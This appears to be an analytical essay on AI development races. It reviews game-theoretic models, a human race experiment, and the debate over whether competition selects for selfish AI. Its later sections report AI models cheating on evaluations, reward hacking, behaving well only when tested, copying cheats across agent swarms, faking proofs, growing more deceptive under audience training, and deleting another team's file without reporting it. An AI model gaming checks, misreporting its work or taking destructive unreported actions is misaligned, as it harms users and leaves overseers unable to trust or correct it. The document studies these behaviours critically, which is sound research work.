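Knowing more about one another can make the teams less safe. If every team's capabilities are public, the leading team takes only as much care over safety as its lead allows, because if it took more, the runner-up would have reason to reduce its own safety and overtake. When the two are nearly level, the leader's safety falls almost to zero. For two teams with μ and e at 1, making capabilities public raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 67 per cent.

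However, adding teams lowers the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. Only weak teams then skimp on safety, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others. When enmity is low and capability matters little, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capabilities than to know only their own. The risk is always lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own.

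The most alarming of these figures assume extreme hostility. On the scale of the two-state illustration, an enmity of 1 corresponds to a C of zero, because a team that hostile considers a disaster no worse than a rival's success. An enmity of about 0.3 corresponds to a C of 2.3. Lower enmity and greater fear of catastrophe have the same effect on a team's choices, because those choices depend on how catastrophe compares with losing.

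### Four strategic worlds

Roussel and colleagues study a moratorium on superintelligence. They return to a choice between two policies because they think governments decide whether to pause or race and do not fine-tune a level of safety. They add three possibilities that the illustration above leaves out. One state may be ahead of the other. The loser may keep some of the benefits, depending on the winner's advantage, W, which runs from 0 (losing is as good as winning) to 1 (winner takes all). And a racing state may still lose to one that pauses, which happens more often when technological uncertainty is high.

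Depending on these values, two states can be in one of four situations. In Preemption, both race because each fears the other's victory more than catastrophe. In Trust, each would pause if it could count on the other to do the same. In Safe Harmony, both pause. In Subversion, the state in front pauses because it is likely to win anyway and has more to fear from an accident. The state behind races because it sees a chance to overtake a careful rival.

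The paper's formulas allow these situations to be located. For two evenly matched states, they give the following ranges of C.

| Winner's advantage (W) | Technological uncertainty | Both race if C is below | Trust decides if C is between | Both pause if C is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 1.6 and 8.9 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 and 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 and 5.9 | 5.9 |

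So a catastrophe that looks worse, a smaller prize for winning and more doubt about who would win all move states towards a pause. Now suppose one state has a clear lead and would win 88 per cent of races run on equal terms, with W at 1 and uncertainty at 0.1. Both states race if C is below about 1.4, only the laggard races if C is between 1.4 and 3.6, and both pause if C is above 3.6. Trust doesn't decide the outcome at any value of C, because a leader that fears catastrophe enough will pause whatever the laggard does.

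Pausing alone makes sense in this model because it can reduce the danger. The state that pauses might still win, and the winning AI would then be safe. In the simpler illustration, a lone racer always wins, so a state that pauses alone gives up the prize and is no safer.

Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments are coming to see losing control as more harmful. They point to open letters, to the AI safety institutes that several countries have founded since 2023, and to a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. This evidence is fairly weak for their purpose. It shows growing concern, but a government can worry about catastrophe and still worry more about losing to a rival. They concede that a state is not a single actor, and that a party facing an election may have short-term reasons to race even if the country as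 a whole does not.

### Why a shared catastrophe may fail to deter

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that a risk won't necessarily stop a race that is already under way, however terrible the risk is. In Tan's model, two players decide when to deploy artificial general intelligence, which Tan describes as AI able to perform all human cognitive tasks. The first to deploy takes the whole prize, V, after paying a cost, I. The AI is safe with probability π. If it is not safe, both players suffer the same loss, D.

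The player who leads therefore expects πV − (1 − π)D − I, and the player who follows expects −(1 − π)D. The term with D is the same in both, so it cancels when a player compares them. Leading is better whenever πV exceeds I, however large D may be. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

Suppose an AI is 85 per cent likely to be safe, with a prize of 1 for deploying it first, a loss of 10 from a catastrophe, and a negligible cost of deployment. Leading is worth 0.85 − 1.5, or −0.65, while following is worth −1.5. Each player would prefer that nobody deployed, but if somebody is going to, each would rather be the one who does. Tan calls the range of prizes for which this is true the "suicide region". The region widens as the loss from a catastrophe grows, because a larger loss raises the prize needed to make deployment worthwhile in itself but doesn't change the prize needed to make leading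 better than following.

Under nuclear deterrence, a state that refrains from striking first survives as long as its enemy also refrains, so the more destructive a war would be, the more reason the state has to wait. In Tan's race, by contrast, waiting does not make a competitor safer, because its rival goes ahead with an equally dangerous system.

Fear of catastrophe can even give a developer more reason to hurry, if it thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's. Suppose it believes that its own AI is 85 per cent likely to be safe and its rival's only 75 per cent. Letting the rival go first then adds ten percentage points of risk, and at D = 10 the expected loss from that added risk equals the value of the whole prize. Tan calls this extra motive the saviour premium, and sees it in the reasons that Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman have given for taking part in the race.

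Tan concludes that a limited AI disaster, or "warning shot", would not slow the race unless it led governments to change what the players stand to gain or lose. Governments could make a company forfeit a large deposit if it deployed an AI without independent certification. They could also require the winner to share the prize. If the two players got equal shares, neither would gain by being first.

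The algebra is correct, but it compares leading with following, so it assumes that somebody will deploy. The same cancellation occurs in the two-state illustration, where racing is better than pausing by 0.425 if the rival races, whatever the value of C. But if the rival is willing to wait, the alternative to deploying is that nobody deploys, and then D counts in full. Tan recognises this when discussing a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation. In that model, restraint can be stable if the harm from misaligned AI would outweigh the benefit of being first. Tan attributes this to RAND's players choosing before the race begins, whereas in Tan's own model the rival's acceleration is the default.

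A warning shot might therefore do more than Tan expects. If it led both governments to raise their estimate of C from 4 to 10, the confidence each needs that the other will not race would fall from 63 to 27 per cent. The warning shot would achieve nothing if each government were already certain that the other would race.

### Rivals who can watch and respond

In all of these models, each side decides once or chooses only when to deploy. Companies can also watch their rivals and change speed in response. The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh published two models of this in 2026.

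*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that develop a technology until each decides to stop for good. Any further advance by the leading firm risks a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop no later than the point at which continuing would no longer be worthwhile even for a firm whose rival stood still. A firm that stops at that point knows that its rival will see this and stop too.

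Competition still makes firms go further than they otherwise would. In one of the paper's numerical examples, firms whose market shares cannot change stop when the hazard reaches 0.3. If progress also wins customers from the rival, they continue until it reaches 0.8.

When firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, there is an equilibrium in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. A firm that stops falls behind, and it remains in danger until its rival finds out. Faster news does not always help, because it can tempt each firm to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself. Trust matters too. If each firm thinks it fairly likely that the other is a fanatic who would never stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With more trust, stopping at once and racing forever are both equilibria, and with a great deal of trust, two rational firms are very unlikely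 to race forever.

The second model came out in September 2026, shortly after Amodei called for "pacing", which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow down in this way without a government making them.

Each firm chooses a speed between 0 and 1 and can change it at any moment. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, below 1, so a firm at full speed advances faster. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is level with or behind safety knowledge. Once that firm gets ahead of it, both firms face a hazard that may grow with the gap. Each firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at rate β as its rival's rises, with α larger than β. If both advance at full speed, each firm's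 profit grows at α − β.

The hazard can change during a race, so Fudenberg and Koh summarise it in one number, the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard at which a race that starts level with safety knowledge would be worth as much to the firms as the actual race, where the hazard can change.

If both firms pace, they move at speed g, their profits grow at g(α − β), and they run no risk. Compared with racing, they give up growth of (1 − g)(α − β) but avoid the effective hazard, so joint pacing is worth more than joint racing when the effective hazard exceeds (1 − g)(α − β).

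That determines which of the two outcomes the firms would choose together, but not whether racing will stop. A firm that slows down alone gives up (1 − g)α, which is more than it would give up if both slowed, because its rival's progress continues to reduce its profits at the full rate. A firm in the lead benefits from slowing alone only if the effective hazard exceeds this higher figure. Otherwise, constant racing remains an equilibrium.

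| Effective hazard | What can be an equilibrium | What the two firms would prefer |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing; permanent joint pacing cannot last | Racing together |
| Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α | Either racing or pacing | Pacing together |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but not constant racing | Pacing together |

In one of the paper's examples, a firm with a small lead would gain from a joint slowdown but lose by slowing alone. The example sets α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard is between them at 0.9. For every unit of current profit, pacing together from a level start is worth 0.40 and racing together is worth 0.345. If the leader slows until its rival catches up, and the rival never slows, the leader gets 0.340.

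Whenever both firms would be better off pacing, pacing is also an equilibrium, because a firm that speeds up can expect its rival to do the same. No row of the table is therefore a prisoner's dilemma, and rivals who can watch each other and respond quickly face at worst a problem of trust. Faster progress in safety, greater danger and more patience all make pacing easier to sustain. Safety knowledge also can't be too far behind at the start, or the leader will prefer to keep racing.

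Hidden capabilities weaken this result. Developers use new models internally before releasing them, so a rival may learn what a model can do only after a delay. During that delay, a firm can race unnoticed and build a lead that its rival cannot later take away. The longer the delay, the larger the lead. If the hazard stays below (1 − g)α however far the race goes, pacing survives only when the delay is short enough. If the effective hazard is at least (1 − g)α, pacing can survive any delay, because outrunning safety is too dangerous to be worthwhile even in secret. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working within companies, such as METR, could shorten the delay. Even then, both firms could still race if each expects the other to.

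This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, whose teams are safest when they know least, but those teams get a different kind of information. They learn how close a rival is and cannot respond to anything it does later, so they can use the information only to judge how much they would gain by cutting corners. Fudenberg and Koh's firms learn whether a rival has held back, and can reward or punish it. It may therefore be safer for companies to reveal how fast they are going than exactly how far they have come, though in practice it would be hard to show one without the other.

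The model also assumes that safety knowledge grows at the same speed whatever the firms do. If safety researchers learn mainly by studying the newest AI systems, slowing down would also slow their research, and so would help less than the formulas imply.

### How people play the game

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment, begun in 2024, that recruited people online and matched them in pairs. Each person played a company. In every round, both players simultaneously chose either Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and also paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players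 shared the prize.

The winner could lose everything, with a probability equal to the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum that differed between groups. The researchers first set this maximum at 60 per cent for one group and 90 per cent for another, and later added a group with a maximum of 10 per cent. Their main analysis covers 338 participants and 2,888 decisions.

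The researchers had registered their hypotheses in advance, and the results did not support them. They expected people facing a maximum risk of 90 per cent to play more safely than people facing 60 per cent, but both groups chose Unsafe about 56 per cent of the time. The group facing a maximum of 10 per cent chose it 64 per cent of the time. A player's taste for risk, measured with a choice between gambles, did not predict how the player would behave in the race.

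The design may explain part of this. In a nine-round race, a single Unsafe choice carried only a 10 per cent risk even in the most dangerous group, and it could win a player the whole prize instead of half.

The researchers then looked for other patterns. The clearest was that a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were roughly twice as high when their opponent had just chosen it. Players also chose Unsafe more often when they fell behind, but the evidence for this is much thinner than the paper's title suggests. This pattern held when both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, and it was statistically significant only when the researchers also accounted for each player's first choice. Because the researchers found these patterns after their planned tests had failed, someone needs to repeat the experiment before anyone relies on them. The patterns also don't prove that one player's choice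 caused the other's, since both players were reacting to the whole history of their race.

In this game, a player who won after choosing Unsafe risked only their own earnings, and the loser faced no risk. So the experiment cannot show whether people would ignore a catastrophe that would strike everyone, as Tan predicts, or whether a shared danger would help them cooperate, as in Fudenberg and Koh's models. It also had no comparison group that played without a competitor. The results do fit the idea that people speed up when a rival does, which would make a rival's first risky move matter beyond its immediate effect.

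Replacing the people with AI would not settle these questions. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave versions of the game to seven language models. Some models chose Unsafe about equally often but responded quite differently to their opponents. Some could recite the rules but failed to track the race or work out expected payoffs, and rewording the task without changing the game could alter their choices.

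### Is racing against a racer's own interest?

According to Roussel and colleagues, Katzke and Futerman argue that mutual restraint is the only sound strategy for rational states, because racing increases the danger of both war and loss of control. This is a stronger claim than that everyone would gain from a joint slowdown, and the models support it only in part. Although both states would do better if both stopped, racing serves a state's interest if it would win by racing, fears defeat about as much as catastrophe, and cannot rely on its rival to stop.

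If one side holds back and its rival builds an equally dangerous system just as soon, the side that held back loses the prize and nobody is safer. Holding back makes more sense if the careful side might still win, or if its slowdown leads the rival to slow down too. The leader is usually best placed to test whether restraint works. In Fudenberg and Koh's second model, the danger depends on the most advanced firm, so a leader that slows down makes both firms safer, at least until its rival catches up. A firm that is already behind reduces the danger very little by slowing down.

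A company may also count only its own lost profits, whereas a catastrophe would harm everyone. Tan finds that even a player who fully counts its own share of the loss deploys earlier than is best for the two players together, and counting the harm to the rest of humanity would widen that gap. In the top row of Fudenberg and Koh's table, the firms do not want a joint slowdown, although the public might. An executive who says he would pause if everybody did gives up nothing by saying so while no such offer exists, so his statement is weak evidence about which row his company is in.

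Trust is harder to achieve when there are more rivals. Two companies that trust each other may still race because of a third. If a state needed to be 63 per cent confident that all five of its rivals would pause, and the rivals decided independently, it would need to be about 91 per cent confident in each.

The competition argument depends on rivals being unable to slow down safely on their own. In most of these models, that is true under some conditions, but the models do not show that rivals must race. When catastrophe looks bad enough and rivals can see what the others are doing, they keep racing because each expects the others to race. A change in those expectations could end the race even if the technology stayed the same.

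## Who decides what AI systems are like when developers compete?

Each competing developer still decides what to build. Premise 5 of the competition argument holds that these decisions matter less than they seem to, because success against rivals determines which decisions last.

Hendrycks (2023) makes the fullest version of this argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. He argues that competition will act on AI much as natural selection acts on living things, favouring systems that deceive people and gain power over them.

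### Three conditions for evolution

Evolution by natural selection does not require genes. The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced it to three conditions. Individuals must differ (variation), later ones must resemble earlier ones (retention), and some variants must spread more than others (differential fitness). Hendrycks gives the example of web browsers. Internet Explorer lost its users to better rivals, and Microsoft built its replacement on the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome.

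AI systems meet all three conditions. They vary because companies, armies and individuals adapt them to different purposes. They resemble their predecessors because developers modify old models to make new ones. Even developers who train a model from scratch reuse designs, data and training tasks that worked before. AI systems also differ in success, since customers adopt some more than others and rivals imitate the popular ones.

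Hendrycks argues that usefulness would spread, but so would the mere appearance of usefulness, because people who reward an AI for answers they believe to be right also reward it for repeating their mistakes. A system built into a firm's daily operations is harder to switch off than one that stands apart, so it lasts longer. And an AI told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told "don't break the law", so it does better whenever breaking the law undetected would be advantageous.

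Testing might not remove such traits. Volkswagen fitted cars with software that lowered their emissions only during official tests. An AI that behaved well only when observed would also pass its tests, and developers would keep it.

Hendrycks calls all these traits selfish, meaning that they help an AI's design spread at people's expense, whether or not the AI intends anything. By this definition, an AI that takes over someone's job has behaved selfishly. The definition makes his conclusion easier to reach than it sounds, because competition for cheap labour obviously favours AI that replaces workers. The claim that competition favours AI that lies or resists being switched off needs further argument.

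### The reply from dog breeding

When Lewontin's three conditions hold, selection will occur, but the conditions do not determine which traits it favours. Suppose 1 per cent of the AI systems in use cut corners, and companies copy their design 10 per cent more often in each generation than the honest one. The conditions hold, and the corner-cutters outnumber the rest after 49 generations. The conditions also hold if companies copy that design 10 per cent less often, but then its share halves about every seven generations.

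The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, base their reply on this gap. They accept that AI meets the minimal conditions, but say that Hendrycks then predicts the traits that blind selection produces. Dogs also vary, inherit traits and differ in how many offspring they have, yet breeders have made many of them meek and obedient. People often kill a dog that attacks them, or at least stop it from breeding. Dogs are domesticated because people control their reproduction, and Boudry and Friederich argue that AI is domesticated in the same way, since people decide which models to develop, release and withdraw.

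Domesticated animals are not always safe. Breeders have produced fighting dogs, and an army could similarly select AI for its ability to kill. But in both cases people would get roughly what they chose, so they would still have a say over design.

Competition can even favour safety. Passengers want safe flights, so airlines compete on their safety records while regulators set standards. Security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 led to costly legal settlements for Pan Am and contributed to its bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich say that nuclear power also became safer over the decades, although critics had predicted that competition would erode its standards. They concede that AI is harder to regulate, because it can fail in many more ways than a reactor and engineers understand it less well. Still, although some of their potatoes turned out to be poisonous, farmers shaped crops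 for thousands of years without knowing about DNA.

Hendrycks anticipated the comparison with breeding. He argues that people who must stay competitive do not choose freely, so when a company selects the most competitive model, market pressure determines its choice. Dog breeding gives his argument some support, since breeders competing for prizes at shows have produced bulldogs that struggle to breathe, a trait few owners would have asked for.

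The dispute therefore depends on who selects AI systems and what the selectors can observe. During training, a judge, often an automated one, rewards some outputs over others. Developers decide which resulting models to keep, and customers decide which to buy. Once AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) work in groups, they also copy one another. A trait can become more common at one of these points and less common at another.

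### Training AI to win over an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens when an audience judges what models write. They had two small language models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches for electronics, campaign messages for political candidates and social media posts about news articles. Each model wrote two versions of each message, and 20 simulated people, played by another language model, said which they preferred. El and Zou then trained each model on its winning versions. In a second method, called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the simulated people's comments. Another model then checked the messages for deception and other harms.

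The text-feedback method had these effects. An untrained model would win 50 per cent of contests against itself. Deception means misrepresenting the product in the sales task and spreading disinformation in the other two.

| Task | Model | Contests won against the untrained version | Deceptive messages before training | Deceptive messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
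| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Harmful messages became more common in 18 of 20 comparisons, which covered both training methods and every kind of harm, including populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour. This happened even though the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. In the other two comparisons, disinformation in Llama's social media posts fell.

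El and Zou summarise the sales result as a 6.3 per cent gain with a 14 per cent rise in deception, but the two figures come from different training methods. With text feedback alone, Llama won 5.9 points more than an even split, and its deceptive pitches rose by about a third of a percentage point. Their summary of the election results combines figures from different models. The social media figures come from the same model and training method, and they are the most worrying because Qwen's disinformation nearly tripled as its posts became more popular.

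El and Zou also showed people pairs of sales pitches, and people preferred the trained Llama's pitch in 520 of 925 cases. So training on simulated customers made the pitches more persuasive to real people, though the deception may not have been the reason. Qwen's pitches became more deceptive but won almost no extra customers, which suggests that some of the deception was a side effect of training that the audience didn't reward.

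The simulated customers also chose once, based only on the messages. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, a detail missing from the product description. Customers could not order the case, find out what it was made of and then avoid that seller in future. The experiment is good evidence about selection by people who cannot check what they are told, but a company that depends on repeat business is under a different pressure.

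### Choosing models by their scores

Developers can examine a model more closely than a customer can, but they also rely on test scores, which a model can raise by cheating. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in how a task is measured instead of doing the task. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports how 22 leading models performed on 23 hacking challenges, with all 1,518 attempts audited individually. Under ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5 per cent of the challenges on average, but they solved only 26.1 per cent without cheating. Some looked up published solutions or read the answers from files in the testing system. A developer who chose a model by its score alone might therefore choose the one that was best at cheating.

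Stricter instructions reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent. But eight models still passed some challenges by cheating under the strictest instructions, and four models cheated more when warned.

The UK's AI Security Institute found cheating in every one of its evaluations of what models can do (*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*). Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic each attempted to cheat in between 7.8 and 14.1 per cent of cybersecurity test runs, according to a Chinese account of the results (茄子, *最新安全评估报告*, 2026). The institute thinks the rate depends heavily on training methods and not only on how capable a model is. If so, developers can do something about it, but they first have to find the cheating, and neither questioning the models nor reading their written reasoning revealed all of it.

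A developer who accidentally rewards cheating may also give a model other harmful traits. mez-coder's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* summarises an experiment by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues in which models that learned to cheat in training also became more deceptive and more willing to take harmful actions. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic had already released, showed none of this on the same tests. So these traits can arise together in training without appearing in the models a developer sells.

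### What the market tolerates

A trait that helps a model pass a test may not help it keep a customer. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it. A test that measured only free space would reward the agent, but the team whose file it deleted would want to get rid of it.

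The scenario comes from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security start-up Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Its reward-hacking test covers 20 models and gives the share of runs in which each one cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Some of the rates below come from a Ukrainian report on the results, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

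| Developer | Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| SpaceXAI | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Competition has so far left developers a great deal of freedom over how often their agents cheat. The highest rate is almost 80 times the lowest, and all of these models were on sale at the same time. OpenAI can sell an agent that hardly ever cheats, and Gemini 3.8 Flash still has buyers, so competition neither forces every developer to build agents that cheat nor punishes cheating severely. Google's own models range from 8.0 to 62.8 per cent, although the company faces the same rivals with each of them.

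That room may shrink, because the figures describe a single moment and selection takes time. They also leave out prices and sales, so they can't show whether a model that cheats often is surviving because it is cheap or already losing customers. Until December 2026, buyers had no public table comparing these models. InternetUA reports that the tracker is meant to help businesses judge the risk of using a given model. If the worst performers now lose business or improve, that would support Boudry and Friederich. If they keep their customers by being cheaper, that would suggest buyers notice cheating but don't mind it enough to pay more for a model that cheats less.

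Buyers can punish a developer only for faults they notice. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has gathered 3,607 public complaints about AI agents. A language model sorted them, placing some in more than one category, and labelled 43 per cent as overeagerness, 17 per cent as destructive actions and only 6 per cent as reward hacking. Nobody has verified the complaints, and the people who post them are not typical users. But the proportions are plausible, because users notice a missing file more easily than a rigged test.

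Developers have much less freedom over other design features. Hendrycks contrasts Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, with later systems. Deep Blue followed explicit rules that engineers could inspect. Deep learning systems, which learn from data or practice, can do far more, but nobody fully understands how they reach their results. Developers moved to deep learning because it performed better, and a company that insisted on fully readable rules could not compete with today's leading models. Competition has therefore constrained how AI works much more than how often it cheats, because developers have less freedom to keep a desirable trait the more it reduces performance.

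### Agents that copy one another

Developers can also lose some control over how their AI systems behave after release, because agents that work together pick up behaviour from each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on this, with six leading models and 20,111 agents. When agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, before seeing anyone else's work. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94 per cent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted.

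Rejecting a cheat did little to prevent more cheating. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected, and 34 per cent cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected one. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated again when given a new problem and an empty record, compared with 32 per cent of those that had seen only an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

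This is strong evidence for retention, since a trait passed from agent to agent without anyone retraining a model. It is weaker evidence for selection, because agents imitated failed cheats as well as successful ones. That also makes it harder to keep agents honest than Hendrycks's theory would suggest, since a reviewer can reject every cheat and still leave examples for other agents to follow. Removing rejected work from the shared record may therefore be safer than labeling it.

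Among 100 Google DeepMind agents, success did determine what spread. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes how one agent, assigned to prove mathematical conjectures, found that it could redefine the symbols in a statement to make it trivially true. The automatic checker accepted the result, and the platform added every accepted proof to a library where other agents looked for good techniques. According to the technology site tbreak, the group had genuinely solved 37 problems and then faked solutions to the remaining 34 in 27 minutes. About 24 per cent of the agents objected by auditing the fake proofs or warning others, but they had no tools to stop the cheating.

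Outside experiments, it is harder to tell how much agents influence one another. OpenAI agents shared exploits on a message board in 2026, but Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* suggests that they were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so they might have cheated without it. Vaid avoided this problem by varying what agents saw.

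### How much correction is enough

People can outweigh competition if they remove a trait faster than competition spreads it. In the earlier example, companies copy the corner-cutting design 10 per cent more often than the honest one, making 110 copies of it for every 100 of the honest design. If developers find and repair more than one in eleven of the corner-cutters in each generation, the design dies out despite its market advantage. If companies copy it twice as often as the honest design, developers have to repair more than half. If they repair only a quarter in that case, corner-cutters settle at half of all systems.

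The example shows why deception matters so much to the dispute. Developers can repair only what they detect, so a trait hidden from testers needs a smaller commercial advantage to survive. Boudry and Friederich object that an AI would conceal selfish aims only if it already had them, so deception cannot explain where selfishness comes from. They also doubt that the trait could build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it. The first point is fair for deliberate scheming, but Volkswagen's software passed the tests without having any aims. The second depends on how good the testing is, and the 2026 test results show that developers detect only some cheating.

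If only one developer removes a profitable trait, its systems lose customers to rivals that kept it, and the trait keeps spreading. Developers can avoid this if buyers dislike the trait, if a regulator requires everyone to remove it, or if removing it costs almost nothing. In the last case, competition can help, because developers copy one another's good ideas. A training method that made agents both honest and more useful could spread as quickly as any other improvement.

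Human selection is strongest against AI traits that customers can see and dislike, such as deleting the wrong files. It is weakest against traits that make money and are hard to detect, or that harm someone other than the buyer. For example, a customer may be satisfied with an AI that persuades voters with false claims.

### When AI systems choose their successors

Hendrycks expects that if AI systems run the development of new AI, people will have less influence over each new generation, much as breeders would if they no longer chose which animals to mate. The generations might follow one another within minutes. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) adds that people can lose control while still nominally in charge, if AI helps them build systems that are more intelligent but harder to interpret.

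Both sides agree about the worst case, in which AI systems copy themselves without supervision and compete for computing power and money. Boudry and Friederich call this "going feral" and think it could produce the selfish machines that Hendrycks fears. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry writes that Darwinian selection is a proven way to produce selfish and aggressive creatures, and that it works in computers as well as in nature.

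They are less worried about AI that improves itself deliberately. They argue that a superintelligent system would plan its own development rather than submit to blind trial and error, so there is no particular reason to expect it to become selfish. This is a reasonable answer to Hendrycks, but they concede the point on which the competition argument depends, because people lose their say over design if AI systems design their successors by their own criteria, even if those successors turn out to be pleasant.

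AI already does part of the judging. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, uses language models to search its test records for cheating because there are too many records for people to read. In El and Zou's experiment, one language model picked the winning messages and another looked for deception. In both cases people chose the criteria and AI applied them, so people kept their influence over the judgments as long as they could tell whether the AI applied the criteria properly.

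People can check an AI reviewer's work without reading every record. If they examine 300 randomly chosen records that the reviewer has passed and find no cheating, they can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of all the passed records contain cheating they would recognise. This takes little work, so even a company under competitive pressure could do it. But it works only while people can recognise cheating, which will become harder if AI systems produce designs and proofs that no person understands.

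## How would competition move decisions from people to AI systems?

Delegation usually begins with advice. At the cautious freight broker, the AI system suggests a price and a carrier, and an employee decides whether to accept. The employee often overrules it in the first weeks, but after a year approves almost everything. By then, each approval adds ten minutes to a deal that would otherwise take seconds, and the rival that has stopped requiring approval is taking the broker's customers.

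As AI improves, human approval becomes harder to justify. Suppose a review costs the broker 5 in wages, a bad deal costs it 500, and the employee catches half of the bad deals. If the system gets one deal in 20 wrong, review saves an average of 12.50 per deal, well above its cost. At one in 50, it saves 5 and only breaks even. At one in 200, it saves 1.25, so the broker loses 3.75 on every deal it checks. At that error rate, an employee who reviews 48 deals a day sees a bad one about every four days, and someone who expects to find nothing wrong will probably start to miss more of them. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) cites a similar finding by Bastani and Cachon that as AI becomes more reliable, it becomes prohibitively expensive to give people an incentive to oversee it properly.

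The broker's calculation leaves out some of the possible harm, because a bad deal may hurt a driver more than it hurts the broker. Past error rates are also a poor guide to a fault that nobody has seen yet, and if every broker uses the same system, such a fault would affect all of them at once.

Still, managers who stop approving each deal can remain in control. They can cap prices, check a random sample of deals and switch the system off if they dislike the results. Much of ordinary management works this way, since no chief executive reads every contract. The managers lose control when they can no longer change course without doing the company more harm than they can accept.

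*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how competition could make people dependent on AI systems. Once business moves at the speed of AI, a company needs more AI to keep up. Its employees lose the skills they would need to take over again. Eventually people's livelihoods depend on the systems, much as they depend on the power grid, and turning them off is no longer practical. This account is plausible, but it doesn't estimate how fast the change would happen.

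### Armies under time pressure

Speed matters even more in war. AI can sort through data from land, sea, air and computer networks faster than officers can, so commanders have a reason to rely on its judgement. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the person who is supposed to approve each action could end up clicking "accept, accept, accept". A small mistake by one side's system might then set off a "flash war", in which automated forces retaliate against each other before anyone can intervene. The researchers compare this to the 2010 flash crash, when US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes.

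They think an army without AI would be outmatched, and they recommend building it into command systems. People would explicitly approve severe or escalatory attacks, and approval of every minor engagement would matter less. This would keep the most important decisions with people if officers had time to make them. But an officer who approves a major strike may depend on AI for all their information about what the enemy is doing.

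Military competition also differs from the freight market. A broker finds out within months whether dropping review was profitable, but most armies go years without fighting a comparable opponent. They have to guess what a rival's automation is worth, so fear can lead them to automate more than experience would. But a government also has a strong reason to keep command of its weapons, because a force it cannot restrain threatens it too.

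### When institutions stop needing people

The argument so far concerns single organisations. Kulveit and colleagues extend it to society as a whole in six claims:

1. Large systems such as economies, states and cultures now give people roughly what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep these systems on course partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems cannot run without human work and thought.
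3. If AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue the rewards more effectively.
5. The systems affect one another, so when one stops serving people, others may follow.
6. If enough of them do so together, people become unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and might eventually be unable to feed themselves.

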